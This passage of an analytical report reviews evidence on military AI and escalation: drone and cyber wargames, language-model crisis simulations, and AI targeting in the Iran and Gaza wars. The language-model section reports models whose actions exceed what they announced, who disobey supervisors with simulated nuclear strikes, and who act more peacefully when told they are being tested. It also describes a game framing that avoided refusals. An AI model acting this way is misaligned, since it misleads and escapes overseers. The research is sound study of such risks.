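Drones might also make people more restrained, because a country that loses one has no dead pilot to avenge and may be less likely to hit back. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this with 28 people with military experience, randomly divided into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an ally's territory. Four teams lost an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three lost a crewed aircraft and the four people on board.

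All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven teams is a very small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance, or about 3 per cent, that the three teams recommending strikes were the three that had lost a crew.

The teams that lost drones still responded to the attack. They proposed, for example, a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts for future drones, or a show of force near the border. Several players worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks but thought a strike would go too far. One team said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Two of the three teams that lost a crew also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, which could have led to more fighting.

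Lin-Greenberg had expected both anger and calculation to matter. Players who lost a drone joked about it, while those who lost a crew spoke more emotionally. But both groups mostly discussed preventing further attacks, and the players thought losing a crew justified taking a greater risk to do so.

He also surveyed 158 American officers, who were given a similar scenario and chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths cannot be the whole explanation. Officers seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious in itself.

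The restraint probably has limits. A Predator is old and fairly cheap, so players might have reacted differently to losing a secret aircraft or a tenth drone in a month. The games also had no opposing team, so they don't show what Katunia would have done after the first response.

A more serious objection is that restraint after an incident could lead to more incidents. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones than its crewed aircraft. Leaders may also send drones where they would not risk a pilot. In a talk described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he argued that conflicts become more frequent as a result, but generally less intense.

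Suppose two rivals have 10 incidents a year involving crewed aircraft, three of which lead to strikes. They then switch to drones, and only 1 in 10 incidents leads to a strike. They would have one strike a year if the number of incidents stayed the same, but four if it rose to 40. The experiments give good evidence that each incident is less dangerous with drones, but they can't show how many more incidents there would be. Strikes that follow the loss of a drone might also be less severe, so even four of them could carry a lower risk of a large war than three over crewed aircraft.

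### Cyber weapons in a nuclear crisis

Many scholars fear that a country whose nuclear command network is vulnerable to cyberattack would use its nuclear weapons early, before it lost the ability to. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* with a much larger set of wargames, involving 115 teams and 580 players, including military officers, government officials and academics.

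Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival. The teams faced two crises, one more intense than the other. The researchers varied whether a team had an exploit, meaning a way to break into the rival's nuclear command network, and whether its own network had a weakness.

| | Weakness in own network | No weakness in own network |
|---|---|---|
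| **Exploit against the rival** | Both sides exposed | Only the rival exposed |
| **No exploit against the rival** | Only the team exposed | Neither side exposed |

Schneider and colleagues looked at whether teams used nuclear weapons and whether they took steps that make nuclear war more likely. These steps included putting nuclear forces on alert, giving subordinates advance authority to launch, automating launch, and attacking the rival's nuclear forces by non-nuclear means.

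Teams with a weakness in their own network showed no immediate tendency to use nuclear weapons first. Teams with an exploit were the greater danger because they became overconfident and attacked the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. In most theories of first strikes, by contrast, the frightened side attacks. The result fits Schelling's argument that fear alone need not make an attack worthwhile, although the game did not test his model.

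Fear still influenced teams with a vulnerable network, which were more inclined to give subordinates authority to launch or to rely on automation so that they could retaliate even if the network was attacked. Both steps reduce the pressure to fire early but make a mistaken launch more likely. This is some of the best support for Horowitz's claim that states unsure of their ability to retaliate will use automation more dangerously. The teams were also confident that these measures would solve their problem, so overconfidence affected the vulnerable side too.

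The two effects could reinforce each other in a real crisis. If a government broke into its rival's network and was noticed, it might be tempted to attack the rival's missiles just as the rival was handing control of them to local commanders or machines. The game could not show this directly, because each team responded to a set scenario rather than playing against another team.

It also treated a weakness as something a network either has or lacks. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that the network's structure matters too. Sending everything through a few central points is efficient, but gives an attacker an obvious target and could encourage deliberate nuclear escalation. A complicated network creates more risk of inadvertent escalation. The danger from a cyber weapon may therefore vary a good deal between countries.

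### What the public will accept

Public opposition could stop armed forces from adopting AI. To see how likely this is, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 across the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries, including Britain and Germany.

Respondents gave their views on six military uses of AI, three involving lethal force and three not. Within each group, the AI either advised a human, acted with a human involved in the decision, or acted alone. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the AI became more independent. AI that could kill without human control had the least support in all nine countries.

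Most people did not extend this objection to military AI in general. Jungherr and colleagues found that believing AI is beneficial best predicted support across the six uses, followed by holding hawkish views on foreign policy. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous killing. Public opinion therefore seems unlikely to stop the spread of decision-support systems, though it might slow the adoption of weapons that choose and attack targets on their own.

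People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may regard military AI as a strategic necessity. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive. Both findings resemble the security dilemma. But these are correlations from a single survey, and people who already favour a strong military may be more likely both to distrust Russia and to support military AI.

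The public's preference for human control also rests on the assumption that the human will catch the machine's mistakes. The West Point study suggests that people differ a lot in how often they catch them. A government could satisfy voters by keeping a person in charge of every strike without making the decisions much safer.

### Would leaders behave the same way?

Presidents and prime ministers don't take part in these experiments, so researchers must judge how well other people can stand in for them. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results, one from the public and one from an elite group such as politicians or officials. The two groups' responses differed in direction in fewer than 2 per cent of the pairs, and in size in just over 10 per cent. This is reassuring, although elite samples are often so small that a real difference could go unnoticed.

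The case for using the public to stand in for elites is weaker on nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz note that other studies have found large gaps between the two groups in support for using nuclear weapons. This need not mean that a change in technology affects them differently, since their support could start at different levels and still shift by the same amount. But in the automated-threat experiments the two groups did seem to react differently, as the MPs did not share the public's view that automation made the threat more believable or an accident more likely. The MPs' answers are the better guide to how a government would react.

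Public opinion can also affect leaders directly. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo ran experiments on members of Israel's parliament and found them more willing to use military force when the public favoured it. If an automated threat frightened voters but not ministers, the ministers might still find it easier to back down.

Nobody knows how much the low stakes of a game distort the results. In one of the two cyber scenarios, between 11 and 21 per cent of the teams with an exploit launched a nuclear attack. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several serious crises. The scenario may have been worse than any of those crises, but players may also take nuclear war less seriously in a game.

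Such recklessness is less of a problem for comparisons. If players who lose a drone and players who lose a crew are both too willing to fight, the difference between them may still be roughly right. But it would be too large if a real president would refuse to order a strike in either case. Lin-Greenberg's players were also planning options for a senior commander, and the civilians who approve such plans may care more about public opinion or the risk of a wider war. Even so, his result seems more likely to hold in a real crisis than the result on automated threats. It requires only that leaders care more about people than machines, and governments have lost enough drones that it can be checked against real cases.

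Larger samples would help, but senior officials have little time to spare, so Lin-Greenberg could run only seven games. Language models are appealing as players partly because they can repeat the same crisis thousands of times.

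## Experiments that let language models run a crisis

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, generates text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. To put one in charge of a simulated crisis, researchers give it a written scenario, a role such as president of a nuclear-armed state, and a menu of actions. The model picks an action, software determines the result, and the model is given a description of the new situation and picks again. The researchers have ranked the actions by severity, so they can score each choice and see whether the crisis is getting worse.

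*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) began the current debate. In each game, one model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. It chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored for escalation, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, though nuclear attacks were rare. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that its developer had not trained on people's ratings of its answers.

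*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 107 national security experts in 21 teams. In a fictional confrontation near Taiwan, players first recommended rules of engagement for a new AI weapon on American ships, then planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. Both models were more inclined than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but they also gave the weapon a larger role. GPT-3.5 favoured letting it fire automatically, and GPT-4 favoured using it only to select targets.

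The models were poor at imitating particular kinds of people. Lamparth and colleagues had them simulate teams of pacifists and teams of "aggressive sociopaths", and found no significant difference in what the teams did.

Later researchers have used newer models, separated what a model announces from what it does, repeated the same question many times and varied its wording. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study of 12 later models in which stronger reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices and models disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes.

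### A tournament of nuclear crises

In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear warheads (1,944 against 347), and the other had a much larger army.

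On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

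Payne also added accidents. Whenever a side chose a nuclear action, even just a threat, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident learned that the more severe action was accidental.

In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. In the remaining game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and neither went beyond nuclear signalling. In 76 per cent of games, at least one side threatened the other's cities or went further.

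Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal, especially for GPT-5.2. Nine games had no deadline apart from the 40-turn limit, while twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached nuclear use in one of six appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself, and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached nuclear use in all eight appearances and won six. It justified one of these strikes by writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

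The models' announcements only roughly predicted their actions. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced 60 to 70 per cent of the time. A rival that had learned to trust Claude's announcements in minor conflicts would therefore have been badly prepared for a serious crisis.

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from symbolic gestures of restraint to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which models chose 45 times, or about 7 per cent of the time. When models de-escalated, they used less force but did not offer the other side anything.

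Three games ended in full nuclear war, and only one of these wars was deliberate. Gemini started it on the fourth turn of a scenario that included a warning of an imminent enemy strike. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and multiple tactical strikes, respectively, and the accident rule turned both into attacks on cities. The final warning was one step below all-out war, so any accident at that point would start one. These accidents resemble the uncontrolled risk of war in Schelling's account of crises.

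Accidents happened in 18 of the games. No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, even though the prompts raised the possibility, and rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Governments that relied on such models to draft crisis messages might miss a chance to stop accidental escalation, although Payne did not test whether a rival would have believed the explanation.

### How much the rules of the game explain

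An essay on the website GreaterWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents in Payne's experiment could only make a crisis worse and that he included them in the models' totals. Payne says that accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's nuclear wars, but he also cites those wars as evidence that the model was willing to fight one. The essay is right that wars caused by accidents don't show that willingness.

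The 95 per cent figure probably overstates nuclear use for another reason. Payne counted every action at or above the step for a limited nuclear strike, but two of the higher steps are threats against cities, not attacks. The highest step Claude usually reached was one of these threats.

The scoring helps explain why the models never made concessions. A side that conceded would normally lose territory, and the rules didn't let the game end by agreement. Territory also decided the winner regardless of how many people died, so the destruction that gives rivals a reason to settle in Fearon's theory hardly counted. But the scoring may not fully explain the result, because models returned to the starting positions 45 times, and a symbolic concession would have given up barely more territory.

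The effect of deadlines is also hard to isolate because, as Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines used different scenarios. In one scenario, defeat meant the end of the regime, and in another, the side that struck first would probably survive. The clearest evidence that deadlines mattered comes from a contest over mineral rights, in which GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games even though the country's survival was not at stake.

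People may behave similarly. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes separate simulations in which nuclear weapons tended to be used when a side was about to lose the conventional war, well before the state itself was in danger. The commentary reports similar conclusions from exercises with human players.

### Asking the same question five times

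In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used single decisions that they could repeat instead of a long game. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country had to decide and adding sentences about the danger it faced. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

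In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Two Chinese models marked the ends of the range: ERNIE recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent of its answers, and GLM in 23 per cent. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

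The models' answers depended heavily on which country had to decide. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

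The most important result for the rest of this research is that models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time but kept the question the same.

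A researcher who asks each question only once can easily mistake chance for a stable preference. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 30 per cent of the runs of a scenario, a single run will make it look aggressive three times in ten and restrained the rest of the time. In a long game, one unusual early choice can also affect the rest of the game, so a researcher learns much less from twenty turns of one game than from twenty separate games.

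Some of the differences Payne found between models could easily be due to chance. Claude reached the level of nuclear use in 86 per cent of its appearances and Gemini in 79 per cent, but each model appeared only 14 times, so the difference is a single appearance. GPT-5.2's change between games with and without deadlines is much harder to attribute to chance. If deadlines made no difference, a gap that large would occur only about three times in a thousand, assuming each appearance is independent.

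Repetition also helps explain why nuclear use was so common in Payne's games and so rare in the benchmark. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 32 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's scoring, his more alarming scenarios and the way tension builds during a game.

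A consistent model is not necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, giving the same answer all five times on 72 per cent of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other.

### Changing the language or the settings

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike less often in Japanese. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on how to deal with one that had no nuclear weapons. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, so each model made only the final decision. Launching always won the game and carried no risk of retaliation, and the prompt said nothing about civilians or ethics.

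When the country was winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 per cent of runs in English and 13 per cent in Japanese. When the country would lose without launching, Claude Sonnet launched in at least 90 per cent of runs in both languages. Five other models launched in most runs in either language.

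The language the model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the question. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the English prompt and told it to write its analysis in either English or Japanese. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. Touchent suggests that in Japanese writing, nuclear weapons are more closely associated with their victims, but could not examine the models' training data to check.

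On its own, the instruction to analyse the problem in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. An official who told a model to think carefully might therefore get more aggressive advice.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its behaviour varied enormously.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | A long crisis without a deadline | 1 of 6 appearances |
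| Payne | A crisis with a deadline | 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | A single decision with five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | The last move of a game that launching is certain to win | 93–100% of runs |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because Payne's cover whole games and the others cover single decisions. But they differ so much that calling GPT-5.2 aggressive or restrained makes little sense without describing the situation.

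Small changes can also make a model less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral scenario from the game by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B. They first lowered its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Reducing it from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38 per cent, and reducing it almost to zero cut the score by 48 per cent.

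They then left the temperature at 1 and asked the model to write down its thoughts before acting. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28 per cent, and asking it to consider ways to de-escalate cut it by 57 per cent. With the de-escalation prompt, the model no longer launched nuclear attacks in any of the ten games.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature, but a test of one small model can't justify that conclusion. Lowering the temperature makes a model's most likely answer more common, which helps only if that answer is peaceful. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, and restraint can leave a country worse off. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model, and the other models exploited its restraint.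 Even so, these measures are easy to apply, and the results are good evidence that much of the escalation in the early studies came from how researchers had set up the models.

### How the models compare with people

A high rate of escalation means little unless we know what people would do in the same game. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players. Some teams in the cyber wargames with officials and academics also launched nuclear attacks, but those games used different scenarios and rules, so they can't provide the comparison.

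*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) directly compared six recent models with American business students, using four exercises that instructors had designed for the students. Three exercises concerned international tensions, including those over Taiwan and Greenland, and the fourth was about a wildfire. The models received the same briefings and options as the students. They chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent of the time in the second.

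Each decision had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students' choices about 17 to 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models did little or no better than chance. Agreement may have fallen partly because the wildfire exercise, where it was highest, had only one round. It is also unclear how well a second group of students would have matched the first.

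Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. The students were somewhere in the middle of the range, and the models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and stability, so the models were not simply more warlike. But these exercises were less extreme than Payne's, and business students' choices are weak evidence of how a national security council would behave.

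Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide data about models, not about human crises. They also suggest why models might escalate more than leaders would. The published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve far more than how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on public texts would learn the threats without the doubts. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the companies that build the models can check it properly without knowing the training data.

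### From a game to a government's decision

A model may respond differently to a simulated war if its prompt reads like a game or a test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including the newer GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of the prompts began with an extra sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values." The added sentence lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell.

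The sentence also changed which factor influenced the models most. Without it, the chance of winning had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models, while with it, civilian casualties had the most influence on 12. This suggests that an obvious safety test could make a model look more peaceful than it would be in use. However, Chupilkin's experiment does not show that models can recognise a test without being told, and the mention of human values may simply have prompted them to consider those values.

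A prompt that reads like a game could have the opposite effect. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike. The launch rates therefore come from a setup designed to avoid refusals that might well have occurred in real use.

Fixed answer options can also distort the results. In the benchmark, GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate in about 70 per cent of their arms-control answers. Jensen and colleagues then asked all eight models a few of the questions again, adding "None of the above" as an option. On arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The yes-or-no format may therefore have caused much of the apparent hostility to arms control. The problem was smaller for escalation, where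 the models rejected the given options in 12 of 64 answers.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have replaced the models in Payne's tournament, so his exact rates are out of date. Sensitivity to the prompt is a more durable finding, since researchers saw it both in GPT-3.5 in 2024 and in the models Chupilkin tested in 2026. An armed force would add its own instructions, documents and software to any model it used, and would need to test the whole system again after each change.

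In these experiments the models' choices take effect automatically, which is the largest difference from real policy. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence those decisions by summarising intelligence or drafting a list of options. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that readily suggests nuclear threats could make such threats seem more normal.

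Inconsistent advice is also risky because an official who already wants to escalate can keep asking until the model recommends it. On about a quarter of the benchmark's escalation prompts, five attempts were enough to get both a nuclear and a non-nuclear recommendation. A careful office could instead run every question many times and treat conflicting answers as a warning that the model's advice is unreliable.

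Nobody knows how much any of this would change a government's decision. The West Point cadets usually resisted wrong advice about an aircraft, but they could check the picture. Nobody can check a prediction about how a rival will respond to a threat. A better test would put teams of experienced officials through the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their decisions.

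## Observation of recent wars: AI targeting and drones in use

Armed forces already use AI for advice in war, mostly about what to strike rather than whether to escalate. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 and used AI to search drone footage for militants' hideouts.

### Preparing a strike with Maven

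Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describe most of the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield.
2. The software suggests targets. A user can ask for all the missile batteries or radar stations, for example, and have them ranked by importance. A language model scans and summarises the relevant documents.
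3. Analysts check that each target is what the list says it is. Military lawyers check that it is a lawful target and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.
4. The software suggests which unit should attack, with what weapon and from what direction, and a commander picks an option.
5. After the strike, the software goes through the damage reports and produces a new list of targets within minutes.

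The third step can take years or minutes. Analysts choose fixed targets such as bases long before a war, and the US military keeps lists of them going back decades. Albergotti's sources said that AI mainly helps find moving or previously unknown targets, which there is much less time to check.

A widely repeated comparison holds that Maven lets about 20 people do work that took some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study examined the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had developed its use of Maven through a series of exercises. The comparison covers how much work the two groups could do, not how many targeting errors they made. Other software and communications also improved over those twenty years, so AI can't account for the whole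 difference.

### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Strikes came faster at the start. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days. It also reports that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That number counts suggestions, though people sometimes quote it as a count of strikes, and some of those targets may already have been on American lists.

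Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, said AI tools helped his staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". Chatham House notes that he also said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. Nobody has published how many of the 13,000 targets began as AI-generated suggestions, how often reviewers rejected one, or how long they spent on each.

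Without those figures, "a human decides" could describe a careful process or a hurried one. If a proper check takes half an hour, 340 targets a day need 170 hours of work, or about 21 people on eight-hour shifts, which is more than the entire staff in Probasco's comparison. Much of the checking for Iran took place before the war, so this calculation doesn't estimate the actual workload, but it shows that finding targets faster saves little labour if people still check every target properly.

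### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The exact number is uncertain because Iran kept most foreign journalists out, shut down the internet and published no list of names.

The best-supported death toll comes from the monitoring group Airwars, which identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission counted at least 156, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). A letter from 25 US senators (2026) gives a higher figure of at least 175, based on press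 reports. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, attributes to Iranian state media a count of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all.

The school stood inside the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building had been part of the base until the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago. According to the press reports that the senators summarise, an American analyst noted as early as 2019 that the building seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a tool with no connection to the database the military uses to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

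The military had at least one more chance to catch the mistake. Cohen's sources said that its databases carried warnings that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war.

The UN mission concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building and rejected the possibility that it was meant for the base next door. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's finding of "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. These findings are compatible with the account of outdated data, since a military can aim precisely at a building it has mistaken for something else. But ignorance is not necessarily a legal defence. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that relying on old intelligence was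 itself a failure to take all feasible precautions.

The Pentagon has not published a final account of the Minab strike. A general from outside Cooper's command submitted findings in April, which the command was still reviewing in July. By then nobody had asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the full review that normally follows a notable strike. One American official told Cohen that the general's inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that it was taking so long because the failures went back years. On 15 October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the November elections. When an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon admitted responsibility in less than a month. Most of what is known about the causes of the Minab strike therefore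 comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame.

### Was AI to blame?

Many people suspected AI at first, but Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who had compiled the target list. Officials also told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Klare is less certain. He writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without enough human supervision, but also that it is unclear whether AI played any role in the strike. On the present evidence, the mistake began with people and a database designed in the 1980s, whose replacement is years late.

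AI might even have prevented it. The school appeared in public business listings, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Software that compared every target with public maps and older images could have flagged the building for review. This would work only if somebody had set up the software to check the database for errors, because a program that treats the database as correct will repeat the database's errors faster.

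The more plausible criticism of AI is that it encourages armies to strike more targets. Suppose an army planning by hand strikes 2,000 targets and makes a terrible mistake in one of every 1,000 strikes, or two in total. If using AI halves that error rate but the army strikes 13,000 targets, the expected number of terrible mistakes rises to 6.5. The war as a whole is then more dangerous for civilians, even though each strike is safer for them.

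The bypassed warnings fit this argument, because commanders who want thousands of targets at once have a reason to accept old intelligence. But the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so there was time to check one building. The commanders chose to hurry, and nobody outside the military knows whether they would have chosen fewer targets without Maven.

There are also too few people to do the checking. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, called targeting a dying career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. He said that even in 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. Reviewers may also trust the system's output too readily, a tendency known as automation bias, especially when they see only a database entry and have no picture to check it against.

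### Who decides how much error is acceptable

Rules of engagement affect how many civilians die at least as much as software does. The clearest example is the dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000. The army approved it for general use after a check of a few hundred cases found it right about 90 per cent of the time. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

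According to the same officers, the army allowed strikes on junior militants that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. That permission mattered more than the software's error rate. If the army makes 100 strikes on people marked by Lavender, and the software is 90 per cent accurate, ten strikes hit someone who was not a militant. A perfect system would spare those ten people, but a limit of 20 civilians per strike would still allow up to 2,000 bystander deaths. Lowering the limit to five would cut that maximum by 1,500.

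Even the number of people marked depended on a human decision, because officers chose the Lavender score at which someone became a target. Abraham's sources said that this threshold changed, and that pressure from superiors for more targets lowered it.

The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement about the software, but there is better evidence that the military loosened its rules on civilian casualties. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported an order from 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers could approve many strikes only if they expected no civilian harm,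 and they seldom had permission to endanger ten people or more. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. Such an order would have raised the death toll whether or not analysts used AI to find the targets.

The United States has also changed how it guards against civilian deaths. In 2022, Congress directed the Pentagon to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose work included updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not strike. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut the centre heavily in 2025. Wes Bryant, who had worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the updates. That September, Hegseth told generals that American forces don't fight with "stupid rules of engagement".

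One former Pentagon official called Minab a natural result of these changes. But the changes can't explain how the error began, because the analyst's note dates from 2019, and Bryant himself said the lists were already out of date when he worked there. The cuts may well have removed a later chance to catch the error. The rules for the Iran campaign are secret, so it is impossible to say how far they were loosened.

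Iran could do little to punish the mistake, apart from using it in propaganda and naming its negotiating team "Minab 168". A nuclear-armed opponent would have more options. If American planners again tolerated old data and mistook part of China's nuclear command network for an ordinary headquarters, they could cause the inadvertent escalation that Acton worries about.

### Drones and nuclear threats in Ukraine

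A war can widen by spreading to new places, involving heavier weapons or drawing in more countries. In Ukraine, drones have clearly helped the war spread to new places. There is much less evidence that they have made the use of nuclear weapons or the entry of another major power more likely.

At the front, small drones mostly help the defender, because troops and vehicles that gather for an attack are easy to see and hit. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in early 2025 that drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister said that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month. In Jervis's terms, this looks like a defensive advantage, which ought to make conquest less tempting.

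Ukraine began the war with few weapons that could reach deep into Russia, but long-range drones let it attack refineries and airfields hundreds of kilometres from the border. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones also attacked two radar stations that Russia uses to detect nuclear missiles. American officials privately objected because damage to such a radar might make Russia more likely to mistake a harmless event for an attack.

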